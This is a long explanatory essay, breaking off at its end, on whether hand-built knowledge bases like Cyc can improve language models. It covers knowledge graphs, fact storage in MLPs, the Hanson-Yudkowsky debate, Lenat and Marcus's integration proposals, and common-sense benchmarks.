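# Can Large Hand-Built Knowledge Bases Improve Language Models? The Evidence from Cyc to Formal Mathematics

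## Hand-built knowledge bases, language models, and the routes between them

A knowledge base is a store of statements about the world in a form that a program can search or reason over. A hand-built one contains statements that people wrote or individually checked. The most ambitious, Cyc, began in 1984 as an attempt to give computers common sense, and its defenders expected later AI systems to reuse its contents. Language models, which came later, are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next or fill in missing words. The strongest ones learned mainly from ordinary text rather than from Cyc, but researchers have connected many knowledge bases to language models in the hope of more accurate answers.

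### From a fact to a rule

The simplest entry in a knowledge base is a triple, a fact in three parts such as (Paris, capital of, France). A collection of triples makes a knowledge graph, a set of points joined by labelled links. If Paris links to France and France links to the euro, a program can follow the links to find the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The graph's builders first agree on an ontology, a list of the kinds of things (city, country, currency) and relations (capital of) that the triples may use.

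Triples suit facts about particular things. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that they are awkward for general knowledge. This is a problem even in biomedicine, where knowledge graphs are common. A drug may raise a gene's activity in one context and lower it in another, and a bare link between drug and gene cannot record which context applies.

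Common sense needs general rules. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give an example: a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The description contains no smile, but six everyday rules lead to one:

- A1. People love their children.
- A2. When someone you love achieves something important and you learn of it, you are happy.
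- A3. Happy people smile.
- A4. A first step is an important achievement.
- A5. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- A6. A daughter is a child of her parent.

In logic, A1 becomes:

∀x ∀y ( Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) → loves(x, y) )

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The rule therefore means that for every x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Because x and y are variables, the rule covers every parent and child, including those no database lists. An assertion is any single statement in a knowledge base, whether a fact like the Paris triple or a rule like this one.

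An inference engine, the program that derives new statements from those in a knowledge base, can now combine the rules with the situation:

1. A6 and A1 together give: people love their daughters. So this parent loves this daughter.
2. By A5, the parent knows that the daughter walked.
3. The description rules out any earlier walk, so this is a first step, and by A4 an important achievement.
4. By A2, the parent is happy.
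5. By A3, the parent is smiling.

Lenat and Marcus set this up as a proof by contradiction. The engine assumes that the parent is not smiling, derives consequences until two of them contradict each other, and rejects the assumption. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation of why the engine concluded that the parent is smiling.

The conclusion is very likely but not certain, because some parents do not love their children and A1 is default-true, meaning true unless an exception is known. Uncertainty also grows with each rule in the chain. If each of the six rules held independently in 95 percent of cases (an invented figure), all six would hold in about 74 percent of cases.

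### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, recalls that the United States had just created MCC to counter Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project. Lenat and Marcus report that by 2023 the work had taken about 2,000 person-years and the knowledge base held tens of millions of hand-written assertions, almost all of them general rules of thumb.

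Cyc's staff found many of these rules by reading ordinary text for what the writer had left out. In a sentence about a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head belongs to the horse, because barns have no heads. A staff member would write that down, generalize it to "animals have heads", and check for conflicts with existing assertions before entering it. General rules saved a great deal of labour. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Cyc's staff instead used the biological classification and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one falls within the other.

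Cyc's assertions are written in CycL, a logical language that can also express statements about other statements, including what somebody believes or wants. Each assertion belongs to one or more of about 10,000 microtheories, which are named contexts in which it holds. For example, Cyc can list several Jedi in its Star Wars context and include an assertion that there are none in its real-world context.

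Reasoning in a language this expressive is slow, so Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. One works out chains of "located in" ahead of time, so that checking whether Austin is in the Milky Way takes a single lookup. The general theorem prover was the last resort, but Lenat's team switched it off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Taking Cyc's assertions without its reasoners therefore leaves out much of what the system can do.

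### How a language model holds what it learns

A language model stores its knowledge in weights rather than in a list of statements. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input text into a prediction. Researchers have traced much of a model's factual knowledge to its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the two main components of a Transformer, the network design behind most language models. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) treats an MLP as a map from keys to values. For example, the MLP takes in a vector (a list of numbers) for "France" and outputs a vector that matches "Paris" better than any other candidate.

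A toy version shows how this is possible. Let f and u be the vectors for France and the USA, and p and w the vectors for Paris and Washington. Combine them into one grid of numbers:

W = p fᵀ + w uᵀ

Feeding in France gives:

W f = p (f·f) + w (u·f)

If f has length 1 and is at right angles to u, then f·f is 1 and u·f is 0, and the output is exactly p. The two facts aren't stored in separate places, since each number in W can contain a bit of both. Once there are more facts than the vectors have dimensions, the keys cannot all be at right angles to one another, and other facts leak into each answer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, call this leakage cross-talk and work out how many facts an MLP can hold before cross-talk spoils the output. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reviews estimates for whole language models, which range from about 2 to 3.6 bits of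 knowledge per weight.

Rule A1 has no fixed key or value, because it covers every parent and every child. To use it, an inference engine matches x and y to particular people and passes the result to the next rule. Nobody can simply copy the formula into a Transformer, because a Transformer has no part that reads formulas out of its weights and no dictionary that translates CycL's "loves" into the vectors it learned in training.

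Plain facts are a partial exception. Dugan et al. and Garcia et al. both calculate an MLP's weights directly from key-value pairs, without the usual training. Dugan et al. then replaced the MLP in a one-layer Transformer with one that held different facts. The model produced the new facts, and its prediction error on the rest of the text rose by only about 3 percent. Both studies used small models and simple pairs.

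Training a model on the words of a statement does not give it the statement's full logical use either. In logic, the assertion that A is the parent of B can be used in both directions, to find the parent or the child. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on facts in one direction and tested them in the other. With ordinary next-word training, accuracy was near zero. Training models to restore hidden words raised accuracy, to 86 percent in one model on facts about invented celebrities, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the name that the reverse question asks for. The models' internal states suggested a separate entry for each direction. These results may depend on the training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models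 from scratch on artificial knowledge graphs that could infer reverse facts they had never seen.

Procedures behave in a similar way. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, found that learning to predict a program's text does not by itself teach a model to carry the program out. Training the model on other programs with worked examples helped. After that, training on the text of one new program could replace up to 100 worked examples, although the model still followed the program less reliably than when it was in the prompt.

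### Five routes into a model

Knowledge can reach a language model by five routes, here with an everyday use for each.

- Training text: people turn assertions or triples into ordinary sentences (verbalisation) and train the model on them, often by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A museum could do this with its catalogue.
- Added vectors or network parts: engineers feed the model extra numbers that they have computed from the knowledge base. A news app could attach a vector for the country to the word "Jordan", so that the model does not take it for the basketball player.
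- Retrieval: a search program finds relevant statements when a question comes in and places them in the model's input. A shop's chatbot gets the returns policy this way.
- Tool call: the model writes a query and another program works out the answer. A phone assistant can pass 3 to the power 73 to a calculator.
- Checking and reward: a program compares the model's output with the knowledge base. A travel assistant's itinerary can go through a check against the train timetable before the customer sees it, or the result of the check can serve as a reward in training.

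Lenat and Marcus propose several of these for Cyc, among them training text and checking. The Paris triple can take all five:

| Route | What happens to (Paris, capital of, France) | Where the fact is when the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model trains on "Paris is the capital of France" and several paraphrases | In the weights |
| Added vectors or network parts | A linking program matches the word "Paris" to the graph's entry for the city, and the network blends that entry's vector with the word's own | In the added vector |
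| Retrieval | A search finds the triple and puts it next to the question | In the input |
| Tool call | The model writes capital_of(?, France) and the knowledge base returns "Paris" | In the knowledge base, then in the input |
| Checking and reward | The model answers "Lyon", and the checker finds no such triple and rejects the answer or withholds the reward | In the checker, and after reward training partly in the weights |

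Facts are easier to correct in a knowledge base than in a model's weights. If a country moves its capital, an editor changes one triple, and retrieval, tool calls and checks use the new version from then on. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts through paraphrased sentences and then continued training with a changed answer. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm a statement, they accepted both the new answer and the old one.

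Language models also reason more easily with a fact in the input than with one learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. On one set of reversed questions, the model scored close to the maximum with the facts in its prompt and close to zero after plain fine-tuning. However, the models got worse as the prompt grew, and for the largest datasets the researchers included only an eighth of the documents.

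### Why a gain needs a control test

If a model scores two points higher after someone connects a knowledge base to it, the knowledge may be the cause, but the model may also have had more training or more parameters than the model it is compared with. A control test removes or scrambles the knowledge and leaves everything else unchanged. If the gain remains, the knowledge did not produce it.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran such tests on several well-known systems that add knowledge during fine-tuning. They compared the matching facts with random facts from the same knowledge base and with random numbers. The scores below are out of 100, and the plain model's scores come from earlier papers.

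| System and task | Plain model | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, classifying entities | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, answering questions about a passage | 84.1 | 86.22 | 86.15 | 86.09 |

Each system beats the plain model by roughly two points, but the two right-hand columns show that almost all of that gain remains when the facts are irrelevant or absent, so it is not good evidence for knowledge bases. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models treated the added facts as noise, which can help training a little. Their result does not cover every method. They note some successes with knowledge added earlier, in the main training run, and report that a smaller, cleaned-up knowledge graph did pass the test.

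A stronger teacher model is another possible cause. Researchers often have a powerful language model turn a knowledge base into training sentences, and those sentences can carry the teacher's own knowledge and reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues used no knowledge base, but when they added a language model's inferences from the training facts to the fine-tuning data, the score on those reversed questions rose from near zero to about the level achieved by prompting. A fair control would have the same teacher write the same amount of text without access to the knowledge base.

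When a model retrieves facts from a knowledge base, its weights may already hold the answer. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate a great many of the statements in Cyc. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the Paris and euro question to show that a model given the graph may answer "euro" without using it. They therefore alter the graph and keep the question fixed. In one version they cut the link the answer depends on, so the right response becomes "insufficient information". In another they replace the euro with the French franc, so a model that follows the graph should answer "franc". Over 4,028 questions, a model given the whole graph chose "insufficient information" in only about 55 percent of the cases with a cut link.

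## The 2008 dispute over whether later AI would import Cyc

In late 2008 two bloggers argued about how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years in AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky studies the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a live debate from 2011. Cyc mattered to them because of what it implied about the speed of AI progress. Hanson leaned toward the view that an AI improves mainly by accumulating knowledge, in which case many groups can contribute and progress should be gradual. Yudkowsky leaned toward the view that a few deep ideas about design matter most, so one group could find them and pull far ahead.

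### The argument for reuse

Hanson took his argument from Lenat. Before Cyc, Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that could modify itself and for a while kept improving. Then its progress ran out, and Lenat concluded that it simply didn't know enough. The argument he built on this, with the step that Hanson added, runs as follows:

1. A system that knows little learns slowly, because learning happens at the edge of what is already known.
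2. The bottleneck in AI is therefore content (what a system knows) and not architecture (its overall design).
3. Content written for one system can be translated for another.
4. No other store of general knowledge comes close to Cyc.
5. So serious later AI projects will import Cyc.

The first premise grew out of two long-standing limits on large software that Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) described in *CYC*. Such software breaks on problems its builders did not foresee, and it takes a great deal of labour to write. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) traced slow machine learning to a lack of starting knowledge and saw two ways to supply it. One was to work out everything that evolution has wired into a newborn, give the machine a body, and let it grow up in the world for years. He chose the other, which was to "prime the pump" by writing down the tens of millions of things that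 a newspaper writer assumes readers know. The machine could then learn as a pupil does, from graded readings and questions. Lenat expected that by about the end of 1994 it would be cheaper to let Cyc learn from online text than to keep typing. He jokingly gave September 1, 1994 as the date on which machines would learn.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, used a pair of sentences to argue that a program could not start by learning from text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat held that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, although anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators finds them trivial. In his view, a program would need common sense before it could pick up common sense by reading, so people had to write the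 first million rules. He wrote that he had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. He also expected progress in machine learning and language understanding to create demand for a system like Cyc.

Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, who helped lead Cyc, had stated the second premise most bluntly in a 1993 reply to reviewers, which Hanson quotes. They wrote that a project can get only so far by working on "empty AIR" (architecture, implementation and representation), and that someone must eventually supply the content. They called Cyc "a shared information resource, which many programs can usefully draw upon" and treated its code as scaffolding, to be changed whenever a piece of knowledge did not fit.

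Hanson wrote the post "I Heart Cyc" in response to Yudkowsky's remark that Lenat had gone from Eurisko to "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson listed the usual complaints about Cyc, including its logic-like language, its focus on answering questions rather than acting, and its secrecy, and said that any project of that size would attract such disputes. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into a new representation if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought. He did not expect Cyc to lead to human-level AI soon, because it seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense.

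In the comments under the original post, Hanson added that AIs that could parse and use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs that could do the same with ordinary human writing, because Cyc is more structured. Another reader asked whether an AI would really skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web.

### Replacing the names with random symbols

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He wrote that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in that order, but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. He also listed things Cyc lacked entirely, including probabilistic reasoning, a theory of decision, and any way to sense or act.

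Yudkowsky's main argument was that any supposed AI can be tested by replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it can still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play exactly as before if its program called a bishop "G0417", because its skill lies in how it searches through moves. Yudkowsky thought that Cyc might still be able to count and to check a few simple sets of axioms for consistency, and he called the rest "fake knowledge".

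One of Lenat's own examples from 1995 shows what the test does. The rule "You have to be awake to eat" becomes, in logic:

∀x ∀t ( eats(x, t) → awake(x, t) )

Here t stands for a time. Add the fact eats(Ana, noon), and an inference engine derives awake(Ana, noon). Now swap the names for random symbols:

∀x ∀t ( G1(x, t) → G2(x, t) )

The engine still derives G2(G3, G4) from G1(G3, G4), but nothing now ties the rule to eating. It fits "anything that burns is hot" equally well, and no part of the program can detect that Ana is holding a fork and infer that G1 applies. In Yudkowsky's view, this was just as true before the swap, and the English names only hid it from the person at the screen.

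Hanson thought this was a terrible test. If someone replaced every word you hear or speak with a random symbol, you could no longer hold a conversation, but that would not show that you had known nothing. He added that computers could already do many things that nobody can train a chimpanzee to do. He thought nobody yet knew whether answering encyclopedia questions was a good early ability to build on.

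A second reply is that rules limit one another's meaning. Suppose Cyc also contains rules under which G1 uses up some of a G5, and a G3 dies if it goes without G1 for long enough. "Burns" and "hot" then fit less well. Lenat's team built Cyc with many such connections. In 1989 Lenat insisted that nobody could enter a relation like LaysEggsInWater unless Cyc also had entries for eggs, water and so on. With enough connections, the whole might have only one sensible reading, just as a long coded message usually has only one sensible solution. But a codebreaker already knows the language of the hidden message, while a program that has only the scrambled rules has nothing to match them against.

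### When the reader already knows English

Language models complicate Yudkowsky's test. A model receives each word or piece of a word as an arbitrary number. If engineers shuffled the numbers before training and kept the new numbering for every later input, the model would learn just as well. If they shuffled them only after training, it would fail, much like Hanson's speaker. The model learns to use the word "eat" from how that word's number appears alongside others across an enormous amount of text. A program that can learn from patterns among meaningless symbols can therefore learn to use a word well, if it has enough of those patterns. Cyc had far fewer statements than the web has sentences, and its inference engine did not learn in this way.

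The objection also loses much of its force when a language model reads Cyc's rules in English. Given "You have to be awake to eat", the model can connect the rule to everything it has picked up about meals and sleep. But a model that knows what the names mean probably knows the rule too, and will say that Ana is awake without any help from Cyc. The random symbols are then useful as a control test:

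| What the model receives | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|
| The question about Ana, without the rule | The model already knew the rule |
| The rule and the question, both in random symbols | The model can follow the rule's logical form |
| The rule and the question in English | Little, unless the model fails without the rule |
| A rule it cannot have met, such as one ward's invented policy on mealtimes | The rule itself supplied the answer |

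A knowledge base can add most in the last case, where familiar words express an unfamiliar rule. Common sense, Cyc's main subject, mostly falls outside this case because its consequences appear many times in a model's training text. Familiar names also carry a risk, since a model may interpret "loves" in its everyday sense and miss the particular meaning that Cyc's other rules give it.

### The bitter lesson

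Yudkowsky's objection was about meaning. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a more general case against building in human knowledge in a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. He described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers put their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and methods that relied on search and learning overtook these programs as computing power became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in the means of making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves. Cyc was not among his examples, though it is perhaps the largest attempt to build in existing knowledge.

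The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still supplied knowledge and had only changed where they put it. Designers of image-recognition networks build in the principle that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture, and other people label the training images. His point also applies to language models, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. Sutton's history is good evidence against hand-coding as the main source of knowledge, but it leaves open whether a small, carefully checked addition could help a model that has learned the rest.

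Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, which is close to Sutton's later lesson. He meant this as an argument against Yudkowsky's emphasis on deep insights, but it also counts against Lenat's method, because cheaper computers can learn from more text but do little to speed up people who write rules by hand.

### The premises against events

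Lenat was right that knowledge speeds up learning. Fine-tuning works because a model that has already learned from a great deal of text can pick up a new task from far fewer examples than an untrained one. But he was wrong that people had to write the initial knowledge by hand. Language models start with random weights, and they learned from text alone to handle sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Cyc also missed Lenat's schedule for switching to automatic learning, and in 1995 it was still "moving toward the transition point". That year he reported about a million handwritten axioms after a person-century of work, while his 1989 forecast had implied about 50 million entries by the end of 1994. The shortfall in entries is less serious than the missing ability to learn, because the two counts may not measure quite the same thing, and Lenat himself thought such totals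 misleading, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones.

The evidence on content and architecture is mixed. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind published in 2017, became stronger at Go than any human without studying human games, which fits Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human skill. But Go has exact rules, so a program can play itself millions of times and always find out who won. Everyday life has no such exact test of success, and the most general AI systems needed vast amounts of human writing, as well as the Transformer architecture and a great deal of computing power. Hanson recognised the importance of what humans had accumulated, but he expected intelligence to consist of many specialised abilities. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still described it as many tools, none of them fully general, and thought AI was probably at least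 a century away. His description is hard to reconcile with the fact that a single language model can now translate, write software and explain a legal contract.

Hanson did much better on whether AI systems would share what they had learned. Yudkowsky had pointed out that nobody could buy a standard database of ready-made thought and plug it into a new system. He argued that even two copies of one program would form their own concepts of an apple and end up with thoughts in different languages, so it would be easier for each to learn from scratch. Hanson answered that new technologies begin with many different styles and then settle on standards, after which sharing gets easier. AI largely settled on the Transformer. Developers now share weights and text, and hardly ever logical rules. They download one another's trained models and fine-tune them, attach a vision network to a language model,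 and sometimes average the weights of two models that were trained from the same starting point. Moving one particular fact between two separately trained models is still awkward, so engineers usually have one model write text and train the other on it.

The fourth premise, that no other source came near Cyc, now looks like the weakest. Cyc was larger and better organised than any other collection of common-sense rules, and in 2008 its structure seemed a great advantage because programs could learn little from ordinary prose. Once models could learn from prose, the web offered far more material on many more subjects, and nobody had to translate it into logic. The successful systems therefore reversed the order Hanson had claimed, learning first from messy human writing, which then enabled them to handle formal notation.

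The import did not happen either. The developers of the strongest language models did not build them on Cyc, though Cyc did find users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. They added new medical information to Cyc and built a screen where doctors could type questions in English. This project added content to Cyc, whereas Hanson had predicted that other systems would import Cyc's content.

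In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky called Cyc "an iota of evidence" against the view that content is what matters, since Lenat had put in large amounts of knowledge and Cyc had not taken off. Hanson replied that Cyc apparently did not have enough knowledge. He later wrote about the debate and admitted that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast". He suggested that it might need more content or that Lenat might have sought "the wrong content or format", and the second explanation has held up better.

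Yudkowsky was right about Cyc's prospects, but not entirely for the reasons he gave. In December 2008 he listed several ways people persuade themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to type in a huge number of common-sense facts. His general objection to this would also have ruled out another approach on the list, running the best available neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, which is much closer to what worked.

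Hanson predicted that serious AI projects would import Cyc if knowing a lot was as important as Lenat thought. They did not. But the prediction also assumed that Cyc would be the best source available, and that assumption failed, so the outcome does not show that knowledge matters little. Language models owe much of their ability to what people wrote down, so Lenat and Hanson were right that content matters. The evidence is against their narrower claim that the content has to be logic written by hand.

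## Proposals for joining Cyc to language models

The developers of the strongest language models did not incorporate Cyc. In 2023, Lenat proposed combining the two in a paper with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for joining neural networks with explicit reasoning. In an obituary of Lenat, Marcus recalled that they had spent a year on a manuscript of nearly 40,000 words about the lessons of Cyc. When Lenat fell ill, he wrote a shorter paper, which came out a month before he died. Marcus considered Cyc neither a success nor a failure. He did not expect it to replace language models, but he thought that AI still had to solve the problem Lenat had chosen.

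Lenat and Marcus argued that language models and Cyc each have strengths the other lacks. A language model can talk about almost anything at the speed of conversation, while Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of every rule it used.

### The five proposals

Cyc could check what a language model writes. A program would translate the model's answer into CycL, and Cyc would look for arguments for and against it and reject what it could disprove. This might catch a story that puts one person in two places at once. It would help less with the case that opens their paper, in which ChatGPT gave a physician a reference to a nonexistent article in a real journal. The article's existence wouldn't contradict common sense, so the only way to check is to look it up. Cyc can query outside databases, but only those that its staff have matched to its ontology.

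Cyc could also write training text. Its reasoners would work forward from its assertions to produce millions or billions of default-true statements, templates would turn these into English, and a model would train on the result. Cyc might also filter ordinary training text, removing statements it infers to be false or repairing them by adding context. For example, it would specify that a sentence about what Jedi can do is about Star Wars. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc would first need a better understanding of English.

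Another proposal has the language model translate English sentences into draft CycL and Cyc repair the drafts, which would include checking whether Cyc can already prove or disprove each statement. To give the model practice, Cyc could then put one of its own assertions into English for the model to translate back into CycL, and the result would be checked against the original assertion.

Cyc could draw conclusions from the last few turns of a conversation and add them to the model's input. If a user says they left a sofa on an open terrace and then mentions that rain is coming, Cyc could infer that the sofa will get wet. Lenat and Marcus also suggest that Cyc could supply a "semantic feedforward layer" inside the network. Feedforward layers, also called MLPs, hold many of a model's facts. They operate on vectors, and the paper does not explain how to convert Cyc's logical formulas into vectors.

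Finally, Cyc could supply explanations and sources. Lenat and Marcus base this on a project by Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, and the Cleveland Clinic. Statistics had linked patients' mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were noise. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes. For example, a mutation might sit next to a gene whose protein speeds up some reaction, leading ten steps later to early osteoporosis. The chain usually predicted something else that the team could check in the patient data, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus do not report how often those predictions held. With a language model, Cyc's chain would show why an answer is reasonable, but the model may have reached that answer in some other way.

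The right-hand column below suggests a fair test for each proposal.

| Proposal | Route | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc rejects false output | Checking | Fewer false answers reach users, few true ones get blocked, and the model cannot do as well by checking itself |
| Cyc writes or filters training text | Training text | The model beats one trained on the same amount of other text, on questions that the added text does not answer directly |
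| The model drafts CycL and Cyc repairs it | Knowledge flows into Cyc; the answer keys are training text for the model | Logicians agree that the repaired formulas mean what the sentences mean |
| Cyc adds conclusions to a conversation | Closest to a tool call, though the model does not write a query | Answers improve more than when the model gets extra time to reason alone |
| Cyc supplies explanations and sources | Checking | Answers that Cyc can explain prove true more often than answers it cannot |

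Lenat and Marcus report no such tests. Other researchers have tested a language model together with OpenCyc, a small public part of Cyc.

### GPT-3's attempt at CycL

Apart from writing training text, every proposal depends on turning English into CycL. Lenat and Marcus show what happened when GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, tried this. The sentence asked whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on September 25, 2022. GPT-3's formula amounts to four statements:

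- There is a blue object.
- It is located in Paris.
- There is a date with day 25, month 9 and year 2022.
- touched(object, date)

At first glance the Cyc team was amazed. But the last line connects only the object and the date, which means that the date did the touching. Nothing in the formula stands for "you". Several predicates (the names of properties and relations) were also wrong, or had the wrong number or type of arguments. In simplified notation, the question should be whether this is true:

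∃o ( blue(o) ∧ locatedIn(o, Paris) ∧ touched(u, o, 25 September 2022) )

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and u is the person being asked.

Cyc could detect some of these errors. If its ontology allows only physical objects to touch things, it can flag a formula in which a date touches something. Lenat and Marcus thought that repairing such a draft translation, with the English sentence available, might be easier for Cyc than translating the sentence from scratch. But type rules don't catch every mistake. If a language model translates "Ana pushed Ben" as pushed(Ben, Ana), the formula is well formed and both arguments are people, so the false statement enters the knowledge base unless it contradicts something already there.

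GPT-3's errors are poor evidence about current models, which can write long computer-checked proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. However, there are far fewer public examples of CycL than of Lean for models to learn from, and everyday sentences depend more on context than mathematical ones do.

### Do people believe that cats can breathe?

The argument for the training-text proposal is that people don't write down facts they know everyone else knows. Lenat and Marcus observe that a web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe brings up tens of millions of pages on related questions, but none on that one. A model that learns from text might therefore miss the most basic truths. Cyc contains such truths or can derive them from general rules about animals.

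Researchers call this tendency reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe".

The argument overlooks that a model can learn something that no sentence states. It could infer that cats breathe from stories about cats that pant, choke or need oxygen at the vet. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar case. "Green banana" is much more common in books than "yellow banana", since writers seldom need to mention that a banana is yellow. Models had to give the usual colour of 198 things that have only one, such as carrots. Choosing the colour that most often came before the object's name in Google's book collection gave the right answer 44 percent of the time, and three small models did no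 better. With five worked examples and no knowledge base, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82 percent and Google's largest PaLM model 81 percent. Without the examples, they scored 71 and 53 percent.

Kamath and colleagues found that size did not solve the problem for models that connect images with text. Captions rarely mention where things are relative to one another, how many there are, or what is absent. They estimated that only 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, actually described spatial relations. On tests involving these kinds of details, open models averaged 54 points below people, and enlarging the models and their training data did not close the gap. But when annotators were told to include such details, training on their captions helped. This supports the idea of writing down what people normally omit, although the annotators described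 particular pictures, which Cyc's general rules cannot do.

### Common sense after 2023

Lenat and Marcus supported their case with mistakes ChatGPT made in 2023. It told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they were not round.

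Models have since become much better at elementary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions built from easy tasks that at least one of five recent models had failed. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to get every repeat and every variant of a question right. Of the remaining errors, 73 percent involved reading images. Only 16 of the questions came under common sense and physical reasoning, so the test covers little of Cyc's main subject.

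Models do worse when a familiar habit suggests the wrong answer. Suppose you want to wash your car at a car wash 100 metres away. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models preferred walking to driving, though the car has to be there. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model toward driving. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers, including questions like this. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 39.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3 percent when allowed to reason at length before answering. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues made a harder set of 1,145 traps by selecting and rewriting questions until a strong model failed. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8 percent of them. Because the researchers chose the questions this way, that score is weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes in ordinary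 use.

The models often seem to have the knowledge but fail to use it. Wu and colleagues took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but still gone along with the request. When the researchers asked about the underlying fact without the distracting story, the models answered correctly in over 90 percent of these cases. That sample favours the researchers' conclusion, since a model that has noticed a problem probably has the relevant knowledge. A second result is better evidence. An instruction to check first whether a task is feasible substantially raised the scores of both models given it, across the whole benchmark, without telling them anything about cars or car washes.

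If a model knows a rule but fails to apply it, training it on many more sentences derived from that rule may not help. Having Cyc check answers or add conclusions during a conversation would work better for this failure, because Cyc would apply the rule when the user asks. But Cyc would first have to translate the request correctly, and then do better than a short instruction to the model, which takes almost no effort to add.

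### Training on what Cyc can derive

A language model might learn from the sentences Cyc derives, even though they already follow from Cyc's assertions and would teach nothing to a perfect reasoner that had those assertions. Similarly, children benefit from learning the multiplication table, although the rules of arithmetic determine all of it. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment also supports this, since written-out inferences greatly improved what a model could do with the facts it had learned in fine-tuning.

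Someone would have to decide which conclusions to write out. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in one step of reasoning, and trillions of trillions in a few more, including the number of thumbs that Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. A billion sentences of that kind would probably teach a model very little. They would also add only one sentence for every ten thousand already on the internet, which Lenat and Marcus estimate has ten trillion. Developers could give the added sentences more weight by repeating them or saving them for fine-tuning, but this would also give more weight to any errors.

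Errors also accumulate along a chain of default-true rules. If each step holds with probability p and the errors are independent, all n steps hold with probability pⁿ:

| Steps in the chain | Each step holds 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

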